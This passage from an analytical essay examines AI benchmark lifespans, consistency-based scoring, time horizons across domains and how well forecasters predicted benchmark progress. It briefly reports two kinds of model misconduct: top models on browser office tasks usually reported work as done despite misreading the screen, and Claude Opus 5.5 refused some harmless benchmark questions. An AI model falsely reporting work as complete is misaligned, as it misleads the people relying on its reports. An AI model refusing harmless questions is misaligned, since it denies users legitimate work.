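5. They removed one variant from each of the 136 families that were left.

The audit removed 46% of the families that had passed the human test. Not all of those had wrong answers, but even a set of short, apparently simple questions can need a lot of checking after adversarial selection.

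The filter in the first step was fairly loose. If five models each answered a question correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one mistake in 20 attempts. As a result, even the models used for filtering did reasonably well on the finished benchmark. The four with published scores got between 60% and 85% on a single try.

Newer models did much better, and the five best scored between 96% and 98% by the time Kelly and colleagues published the benchmark in November. Single-try accuracy was therefore already saturated at release, by the rule used for the earlier table of lifespans.

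The filter apparently found weaknesses that models of that period shared, not just quirks of the original five filtering models. GPT-5.5, one of those five, scored 84.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which played no part in the filtering, scored only 87.2%. The weaknesses lasted only a few months, until the next generation, when GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8%.

The results also cast some doubt on using human difficulty to predict difficulty for models. Across 19 kinds of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. The questions were all simple, so the pattern may not hold for expert work, but it gives benchmark builders a reason to test items on models instead of relying on how hard experts find them.

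### Requiring consistent answers

Kelly and colleagues kept their benchmark informative by changing the scoring rule. They ask each question six times and calculate the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be correct. If c of the six answers are right, that chance is

score for one question = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Six right answers give 100%, five give 33%, four give 7%, and three or fewer give zero. The score for a family is the product of its four question scores.

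Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times and makes one mistake. Its ordinary accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%, but its family score is 33%.

This rule spreads out the best models' scores. Their average falls from about 97% on a single try to 86% on the family score, where GPT-6.2 Astra gets 92.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon gets 80.5%. Based on the published error margins, the best and fifth-best models are about three standard errors apart on the family score, but only about 1.5 apart on single tries, a gap that chance could explain. The stricter rule therefore lets the benchmark separate the top five again without new questions.

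Requiring consistency may extend a benchmark's life only briefly, because a stricter rule leaves models more room to improve but does not slow their progress. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a family score of 83.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90% by late November. If 90% marks the approach of saturation, requiring consistency delayed it by less than three months after single-try accuracy had reached 96.8%.

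The family score is also more sensitive to faulty questions. If five of the 544 questions had wrong answers in the key, each in a different family, a model that answered every question correctly would score 99.1% on single tries but only 96.3% on the family score, because each error would fail a whole family. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have reached the stage where such errors would matter. It almost never solves about a dozen of the questions and gets nearly all the others right every time, so it could gain little by becoming more consistent. A second model reviewed the wrong answers from all 18 models tested and judged only 3% of them possibly correct, which suggests that most of the remaining failures are real.

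Some of the differences also reflect factors other than ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. This is reasonable for measuring reliability, but someone tracking visual or reasoning ability might prefer to exclude refusals.

People are not perfectly consistent either. They got 90.8% of the final original questions right, and if their mistakes were independent, a person with that accuracy would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only about 21% of the time. The researchers did not test people on repeated attempts or on the variants, so the human family score is unknown.

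Repeated attempts are cheap for short questions but expensive for long tasks. One full run of FrontierMath Erdős could cost up to $20,400 per model, so six runs could cost more than $120,000. Builders of long-task tests could instead limit the budget for each problem, as Adamczewski and Bloom do, or give more credit for efficient solutions.

ARC-AGI-3 rewards efficiency by comparing the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. The best score still rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September. That result depended on software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A builder who makes the scoring stricter therefore also has to specify what software models may use, because changing the software can raise scores more than a new generation of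 models does.

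## Task type and language

Benchmarks on some subjects seem to last longer than others. In mid-2025 the best models could do programming tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, yet they often failed at two-minute chores on an ordinary desktop computer. Those chores may simply have been harder for models at the time, and a benchmark builder can make a test harder in any subject, so this gap doesn't show that computer-use benchmarks last longer because of their subject. Subject has its own effect only if scores on equally difficult tests rise at different speeds in different subjects.

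### METR's comparison across domains

METR's time horizon offers one way to compare subjects. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks that ranged from one second to 30 hours, then fitted this curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Ho and colleagues use the same S-shaped curve, but with a fitted difficulty in place of human time. The horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, when it reached 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

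In July 2025 METR extended the method to computer use, mathematics contests, scientific questions, questions about videos, driving and simulated robotics (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The benchmarks included OSWorld for tasks in ordinary desktop programs, AIME for mathematics, GPQA for science and Video-MME for videos, along with data on Tesla's driving software. The growth figures below for mathematics and driving come from an early version of the comparison.

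| Domain | Time horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One to two hours | Doubling every four to seven months |
| Mathematics contests | Similar to software | About 50-fold in a year |
| Driving (Tesla) | Similar to software | About sixfold in three years |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar trend to software |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the results as similar exponential trends at different levels. "Similar" is loose, because the mathematics figure implies a doubling about every two months and the driving figure about every 14 months. Tesla may also be unrepresentative of self-driving in general, because Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is arguably ahead but did not publish comparable data.

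### Why a lower level means a delay

If the horizon in one domain is 1/k as long as in another, and both double every d months, the weaker domain is d × log₂(k) months behind. A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or two to two and a half years at the 2025 pace of one doubling every 135 days. This agrees fairly well with the history of software tasks. Computer-use agents had a horizon of one to three minutes in mid-2025, and GPT-4 had reached four minutes on software tasks in March 2023, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

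The delay helps a builder only if tasks in both domains take people equally long. In mid-2025, tasks eight times as long as models could do, as in the earlier example, would have been 16-minute chores on a computer or 16-hour programming tasks. At the same pace, both benchmarks would have lasted about 13 months. The same three doublings would take about six months at the growth rate for contest mathematics and three and a half years at Tesla's. When tasks are set at the same multiple of what models can do, how long a benchmark lasts therefore depends on the domain's growth rate, not its current level.

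Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern within software. They scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. When the required success rate was 80% instead of 50%, horizons were four to six times shorter, but the doubling time was almost the same, at 204 days.

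Comparisons of horizon levels between domains are fragile because they depend on whom the researchers time. When METR tested tasks from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. This kind of error multiplies every horizon in a domain by the same factor, so it doesn't change the growth rate, but an error that varies with task length does. On SWE-bench Verified, horizons appeared to double every 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on METR's own tasks, possibly because the time estimates for easy problems were too low.

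### Where each domain stood by late 2026

Computer use can test the delay explanation. Epoch AI reported that people scored about 73% on OSWorld and took a median of 112 seconds per task, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%. If the horizon was two minutes in July 2025 and kept doubling every 135 days, it would have reached roughly half an hour by December 2026, and short office chores should have become easy for AI systems.

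Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which agents saw only as screenshots. Three models scored 98%. The company looked for ways to make the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use, so it published its findings instead of a benchmark. The benchmark's lifespan was therefore zero, although the domain had looked unusually resistant the year before.

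| Domain | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 88% on GPQA | 96% on GPQA |
| Research mathematics | 6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98% on the corrected version |
| Software | Horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) | Up to 27 hours, on newer tasks |
| Computer use | Just over 40% on OSWorld | 73% on OSWorld 2.0 |

The newer version of OSWorld still has some room. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

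### Lifespans by subject

Comparing lifespans across subjects is difficult because benchmark builders favoured different subjects at different times. MMLU lasted 52 months and GPQA 24, although both consist of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. That 28-month gap is larger than the 6-month gap between GPQA and the two agent benchmarks in the earlier table, CORE-Bench and Cybench, which lasted 18 months each.

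A fairer comparison uses tests from the same period and allows for their starting scores. The lifespan formula allows for starting scores by measuring progress in logits. The last column below shows how long the best score would take to rise from 10% to 90% at its observed rate.

| Benchmark | Subject | Rise in best score | Months taken | Months from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | 3.0% to 72.9% | 9 | 9 |
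| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | 6.25% to 97.6% | 14 | 10 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 23.3% to 80.3% | 8 | 14 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 13.4% to 65.0% | 20 | 35 |

Humanity's Last Exam is the slowest by a wide margin. Errors in its answer key account for part of this, but the estimate is still 23 to 30 months if those errors cap scores at between 71% and 82%. The estimate for GPQA is similar, at about 28 months after subtracting lucky guesses, though part of the rise in its scores came during a period of slower progress. Broad question sets may last longer because their difficulty varies more from item to item, or because a model cannot work out an obscure fact that it never learned.

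This evidence is only suggestive because most subjects have just one benchmark. Faulty problems, corrections and tool use also affect several scores. Still, the result goes against the common view that knowledge tests stop being useful first.

Another rough comparison shows less difference between subjects. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which models caught up with human experts, including graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Models repeatedly went from well below the experts to their level or above in one to two years. The review covers only subjects where models did catch up, so it doesn't show how long the others will take.

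### Multilingual benchmarks and the problem of age

The 60-benchmark study by Akhtar and colleagues also compared 44 English-only benchmarks with 16 multilingual ones. The researchers expected the English-only benchmarks to saturate faster, because developers train models mostly on English text. These benchmarks were saturated more often, but they were also older, at 48.9 months on average compared with 32.9, and the researchers concluded that age largely explains the difference.

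Age is a possible confounder because it differs between the groups and may also affect saturation. Suppose half of old benchmarks and a quarter of young ones are saturated, whatever their language. The group with the larger share of old benchmarks would then have a higher saturation rate.

| | Old, saturated | Young, saturated | All, saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-only | 16 of 32 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 19 of 44 (43%) |
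| Multilingual | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |

In this example, language makes no difference among benchmarks of the same age. The multilingual group still looks 12 points better overall because three quarters of its benchmarks are young.

In the real data, age may explain less than Akhtar and colleagues suggest. The saturation rates of their youngest and oldest groups differ by only 11.6 percentage points, although the groups are more than 36 months apart on average. If the trend is steady, an age difference of 16 months would account for no more than about five points. Chance could easily account for more, since the difference between groups of 16 and 44 has a standard error of about 15 points. The study gives no good reason to expect that adding languages makes a benchmark last longer, but it could have missed a fairly large benefit.

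Any benefit from adding languages probably depends on which languages they are and where the items come from. On a translated test such as the Indian-language version of MMLU, a model that can already answer an item in English needs only to process the translation. Tests written in languages with little training text might be harder, but that difficulty could prove temporary, as with computer use.

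### Perception and physical tasks

Akhtar and colleagues left out benchmarks that use images, so their results don't show how long perception benchmarks last, even though perception is one of the main areas where benchmarks may last longer. Their sample includes ARC-AGI only because its coloured grids can be written as numbers.

Some visual tests that are easy for people have been surprisingly hard for models. In VPCT, for example, the model sees a picture of a ball and some ramps and has to predict which bucket the ball will fall into. Ho and colleagues included VPCT in their chart of the most challenging benchmarks, although they rated FrontierMath Tier 4 as substantially harder. Poor perception was also one reason for models' short time horizons in computer use.

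Perception remains a weakness. On the office tasks from Artificial Analysis, the top models lost points mostly by misreading the screen, and usually reported the work as done anyway. When they could use code tools instead of the browser, they scored two to three points higher at a half to a third of the cost. Most errors on Humanity's First Exam were also perception errors.

But in both of those tests the best models got at least 96% right on a single try. Even if a weakness causes most of the remaining errors, there may be too few errors to keep a benchmark useful. Epoch AI also found that models made rapid and consistent gains in visual understanding, as well as in mathematics and coding, over the year to mid-2025.

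The case for physical tasks is stronger. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford HAI's 2026 figure that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, and Tesla's driving record improved far more slowly than AI performance in contest mathematics. A plausible reason is that a developer can run thousands of attempts at a programming problem at once, while a robot needs several minutes and a real kitchen for each attempt at loading a dishwasher. Better simulators would reduce this difference.

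A score of 12% doesn't by itself show that a benchmark will last, because FrontierMath Tier 4 started at half that. A forecast would require several years of results on the same household tasks. The household benchmarks also measure robots and their control software, so they may not help much in ranking the language models that most builders want to compare.

### Two hard cases

Models scored near zero on ARC-AGI for years, so its puzzles looked like a type of task they could not do. People could manage even the second version, succeeding in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still listed these puzzles among the more durable human advantages, citing results from the end of 2025, although Land's system had reached 72.9% five months earlier.

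A benchmark builder who relied on the subject's record up to 2024 would have greatly overestimated how long ARC-AGI-2 would last. The scores stagnated and then rose sharply, a pattern that Ott and colleagues had described.

It is harder to judge how long tests of professional work will last, because current ones still separate the leading models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra leads overall but does badly at software engineering. A mixed benchmark like this may last longer than its individual parts, since models have to do well in every field before their total scores approach the maximum.

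Each field has only about 19 tasks, though, so the rankings within each field are uncertain. If each task is either passed or failed and scores are near 50%, two models' scores would need to differ by about 32 points in one field to rule out chance, compared with about 10 points on the whole test. GDPx came out in November 2026, so it has been out for only weeks.

Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) gives another reason to think that models still have room to improve on professional tasks. She tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general capabilities index. However, performance on GDPval roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models, according to Margondai and colleagues. Kan and colleagues chose their 11 fields because they expect frontier models to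 have the most impact there, and that expected impact also gives developers a strong reason to train models for those fields.

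## How well forecasters predicted which benchmarks would last

Besides fitting curves to past scores, a builder can ask people to forecast how a benchmark will fare. Forecasters might be good at predicting the score the best model will reach by a certain date, or at predicting which of several benchmarks will last longest. A builder choosing between designs mostly needs the second kind of prediction. A forecaster who predicts every score 20 points too low can still rank the benchmarks correctly, and one with a small average error can rank them incorrectly.

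Most published forecasts are about scores rather than lifespan, but forecasters who expect models to score 88% on one benchmark and 40% on another by the end of the year presumably expect the second to last longer. A few surveys have asked directly when models will reach a certain level.

### The 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament

In mid-2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. One was MATH, on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was startled, because he had thought the problems would stay hard for longer. He noted that scores would reach about 80% in 2028 if the trend continued.

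Models reached 50.3% on MATH by June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast. On MMLU, the forecasters had expected 57% by then, and the best model scored 68%. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress was slower than they expected on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether image classifiers still work on pictures altered to fool them, but the result was within the range they had thought possible.

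Some of the overconfidence may have come from the platform. A contestant who commented on *AI forecasting one year in* explained that Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be. They thought there was a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have covered the MMLU result, but a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have been above their 95th percentile.

The contest's forecasts were no better at predicting lifespan. They implied MATH would take years longer than MMLU to saturate, but MATH-500 and MMLU both lasted 52 months in the earlier table of lifespans. By July 2025 the top five models scored above 98% on MATH-500, about three years before the trend would have reached 80%.

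Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes an hour-long session in which he and his research group listed considerations and looked up relevant facts. In 2022 he believed that AI experts were underestimating progress even more than the Hypermind forecasters were. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he compared several groups and concluded that the experts had done pretty well.

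One of those groups came from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. The tournament's 169 participants were experts in various fields and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts about world events. In 2025 the institute reviewed the questions whose answers were known. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

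| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Faster AI progress makes all four outcomes more likely, so the forecasters' errors are closer to one large mistake about the speed of progress than to four separate ones. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about one in 32,000 and the experts' to about one in 500.

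The participants were not cautious about technology in general. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That comparison covers all 38 resolved questions, many about rare events or quantities that change slowly, so it does not show that the rule would have worked for benchmarks. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the rule either.

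These probabilities measure how much each result surprised the forecasters. They can't be used to test how well the forecasters ranked the benchmarks, because they don't indicate which one the forecasters expected to last longest.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

A survey by AI Digest, which explains AI progress, is a better test because the same people forecast scores on five benchmarks for the same date. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025.

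| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Forecast error | Error in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | Under 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points | 9 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points | 5 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points | 3 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points | Under 1 |

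RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems. The starting scores include results for OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open. The last column shows each error divided by the benchmark's average monthly gain during 2025.

On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecasts were off by an average of 10.1 points, while a forecast of no progress would have been off by 30. Across all five benchmarks, the average error was just under four months of progress, which is a good result for forecasts made about a year ahead.

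Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained it, almost exactly what well-calibrated forecasters would achieve. The share varied from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. However, fewer than 40% of respondents gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

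Two of the outcomes are less reliable than they appear. Evaluators tested the top-scoring model on only five of RE-Bench's seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasters were partly predicting scores on a version of the test that did not exist yet.

### Whether the forecasters got the order right

The forecasters expected scores to be highest on SWE-bench Verified, followed by Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. Cybench ended narrowly ahead of SWE-bench Verified, and the other two were in the expected places. The forecasters therefore ordered five of the six pairs correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time.

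But anyone could have got the same order by ranking the benchmarks by their starting scores on the leaderboards. OSWorld and FrontierMath are a better test of the forecasters' skill because both started at about 24%. The forecasters expected OSWorld to reach 60% and FrontierMath only 40%, and they were right that OSWorld would rise much faster.

Part of that difference came from timing. About a third of the respondents answered before o3, when the best score on FrontierMath was 2%. Those who answered afterwards gave a median forecast of roughly 50%, about 10 points above the final result but still below the forecast for OSWorld. They seem to have known something about the two tests that the starting scores did not show.

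Events in 2026 also fit the forecast order fairly well. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored close to 100% on Cybench with repeated attempts, and OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. FrontierMath, where forecasters had expected the lowest scores, remained useful for longer, but by September OpenAI was describing even the benchmark's hardest tier as saturated. At the end of 2025, scores on Cybench had been 41 points higher than on FrontierMath, but Cybench saturated only about seven months earlier.

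### An accurate forecast that was partly luck

The FrontierMath forecast was the most accurate of the four scored in per cent, but few individual forecasters were that accurate. The median was about 30 points too low among those who answered before o3 and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. Combining the two groups gave 40%, which was almost exactly right. If the survey had opened a month later, the forecast would have been noticeably less accurate.

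Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, also overestimated performance on FrontierMath at one point. Their median forecast in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, with the middle half between 52% and 78.5%. The actual score was well below that range and close to a later estimate of 42.4%. Only 15 people had contributed to the earlier estimate and 22 to the later one.

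Other forecasters on Metaculus were more cautious about a nearer date. In March 2025, 14 of them gave an 18% chance that a language model would solve at least 40% of FrontierMath problems by mid-May (Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025)), and no model did.

Epoch AI's writer made a similar mistake in May 2025, when he predicted that scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were labelled undergraduate level and half graduate level, so he reasoned that a model that could handle graduate problems should solve most of the set. In hindsight, he thought the labels were a poor guide to what models could solve and that he had overreacted to o3.

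### Forecasts that were too fast on software

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of forecasters expecting too much. The median survey forecast was 88%, and AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, had forecast even faster gains. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%.

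Survey respondents gave sensible reasons for their forecasts. They expected reasoning models to do well on programming, knew that developers were working hard on this benchmark, and pointed out that scores usually rise quickly once they are in the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI thought all these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that scores did not end up closer to 90%.

Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were responsible. Other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. But OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in about 82 of the 500, so a model that hadn't memorised answers could score at most about 84%. The survey median was above that limit, so the forecasters may have judged the models' ability roughly correctly but not allowed for the faults in the test.

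### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026. Traders on the prediction market Manifold bet on one of its questions, which asked for the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of that year. At one point they thought a score between 60% and 80% was most likely and gave a score of 90% or more only a 4% chance (Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*). Their median was about 68%. GPT-6 Astra reached 98% by September.

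GPT-6 Astra took a corrected version of the test, which may help explain the apparent 30-point error. Epoch AI had fixed 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all 19 had wrong answers in the original key, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 60%. A trader who foresaw the progress in AI but not the corrections could therefore have made a forecast close to the market's. However, the market's rules did allow for an updated version of comparable difficulty.

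Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has collected longer-range forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (*Introducing LEAP*). The institute pays participants partly according to their accuracy.

In the panel's first surveys, only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public gave a median forecast of at least 90% for AI scores on FrontierMath's first three tiers by the end of 2030 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025)). By September 2026, a model had solved almost all of the harder fourth tier, so it could very probably score above 90% on the corrected versions of the easier tiers too. Most of the experts therefore seem to have predicted this score more than four years too late. But no model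 could have reached 90% on the version they were asked about, because its answer key had too many errors.

The panel also estimated when AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that mathematicians chose in 2000. This is in effect a forecast of how long a test of unsolved problems would last. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

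### A hard coding test with 15 problems

LEAP's forecast for a difficult programming test, the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, proved wrong even sooner. In November and December 2025, the experts' median prediction for the best score was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

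The result is less dramatic in terms of problems solved. A reader commented that the relevant set had only 15 problems. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of five out of 15 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so a model of the same ability might have scored 20% with slightly worse luck.

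New problems arrive regularly, and the institute says the final answer to its question can't now be lower than 33%, even if models do worse on later sets. Counting the best result from several small sets favours high scores, which an expert who expected steady progress on a fixed test could easily have missed. The experts' predicted dates still seem to have been far too late, but by less than five years.

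### Two forecasts that do not fit together

In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, respondents predicted METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, both as a score and as a date. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

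In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for when the horizon would reach eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

The experts' two answers imply very different speeds:

- Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December takes 1.2 doublings, or about seven months for each.
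- Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings. If that happens during 2030, each one takes about two and a half to just over three years.

The first speed is close to METR's long-run trend. The second would mean progress slowing to about a quarter of that speed from 2027. Many of the experts probably answered the question about the date without working out what their short-term forecast implied, though some may expect a slowdown. The superforecasters' short-term forecasts and dates are more consistent with each other, and imply that each doubling after 2026 takes 10 to 20 months.

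Models may already be close to the eight-hour mark. METR's November estimate of up to 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter. That would put the 80% horizon at about 4.5 to 7 hours on newer tasks, above every group's median forecast for the end of the year.

When METR asked experts and superforecasters what would count as evidence of accelerating AI research, many already expected models to saturate RE-Bench by 2027 (*Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration*, 2025). By the end of 2025, the best score was 1.13, slightly above the human experts' level. If saturation means matching human experts, the forecast was right, and models reached that level a year before the forecast date. But the highest possible score is about 1.82, so models still had a lot of room to improve.

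### What builders and consulted experts expected

Benchmark builders have made similar mistakes about their own tests. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported in 2021 that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as more scale. The prediction about algorithms was right, but the builders could not have known that useful ones would arrive within about a year.

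More than 60 mathematicians helped build FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *The FrontierMath Benchmark*. Terence Tao, one of the Fields medallists Epoch AI consulted, expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. The best score rose from 2% to about 25% within roughly a month of the benchmark's announcement. It reached 50% after 16 months, and after 22 months a model had solved nearly all the problems in the corrected Tier 4.

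Humanity's Last Exam was less confident in its test, saying in early 2025 that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of that year. The top score Lee reported in April 2026 was still 44.7%, but a model with tools had reached 57.9% by the middle of 2026. On these figures, the forecast was a few months too early, although the paper had called the result plausible rather than likely.

Together, these comments suggested that FrontierMath would outlast Humanity's Last Exam, but the opposite happened. By September 2026, the best model scored 98% on the corrected version of FrontierMath's Tier 4 and 65% on the exam. Errors in the exam's answer key explain part of the gap. Even if these errors limit scores to between 71% and 82%, the best model had reached only 79% to 92% of the maximum.

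Tao and the other mathematicians could judge how hard the problems were for people. To predict the order, they would also have needed to know how quickly models would improve at research mathematics compared with answering obscure questions from many fields, which mathematicians have no particular reason to know.

Benchmark builders can also misjudge the quality of their own tests. In late 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath's problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate, which implied a score ceiling of at least 90% (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*). The following year it corrected or removed 42% of the problems.

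ARC-AGI-3's builders expected models to need many more actions than people even after learning to solve a game. Because the benchmark scores efficiency, this would have kept scores low for some time. But according to ARC Prize, frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules. Models also mastered many of MirrorCode's early tasks sooner than its builder expected.

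### Why the forecasts missed

Epoch AI thinks forecasters misjudged Cybench mainly because some of them ignored how quickly scores had already risen. Of the few dozen respondents who explained their reasoning, many described the tasks as hard without extending the existing trend. Some also thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

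Cybench's starting score may also have misled forecasters. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), no result for o3 had been published when the organisers reviewed the question, though they expected it to score far higher than o1. They also didn't know about an evaluation by the US AI Safety Institute while the survey was running. If the true starting score was well above 35%, part of the 20-point error came from using an outdated score.

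However, past trends are not enough by themselves. The respondents who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified had used past trends and had correctly observed that scores tend to rise fast in the middle of the range, but they needed a better estimate of the ceiling.

New methods also cause forecasting errors. At the time of Steinhardt's contest, the published results on MATH came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without step-by-step reasoning or a vote among many attempts. Google's Minerva used both to reach 50.3%. OpenAI's o3 had a similar effect on FrontierMath. Forecasters can't be expected to know when such a method will appear, but several have appeared in recent years, so they could widen their ranges.

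Forecasters also tend to overreact to unexpected progress once it has appeared. The predictions of those who answered after o3 went from far too low to somewhat too high. Ryan Greenblatt's expectations changed in a similar way. In 2025 he shifted his estimate of when AI would automate research to a later date, partly because he had not seen unusually fast progress that year. Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 then performed well above his expectations, and Opus 4.6 exceeded them again, as he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

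A low starting score can also mislead forecasters. They saw scores of 6.9% on MATH and one problem in 15 on LiveCodeBench Pro, and expected years of slow progress. As the S-shaped formula shows, such scores are of little use for predicting later progress. But the 2025 survey respondents predicted FrontierMath well, expecting a rise of 16 points from its low score after o3, and it rose by 17.

Differences in progress between areas are harder to predict than the overall speed of progress. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. If she had judged the areas equally well, AI's progress relative to her forecasts should have been about the same in each.

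In August she reviewed the results in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and she considered it to have achieved, in spirit, the harder mathematics task of writing a publishable paper. In logistics, it was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it clearly could not organise a wedding. She estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

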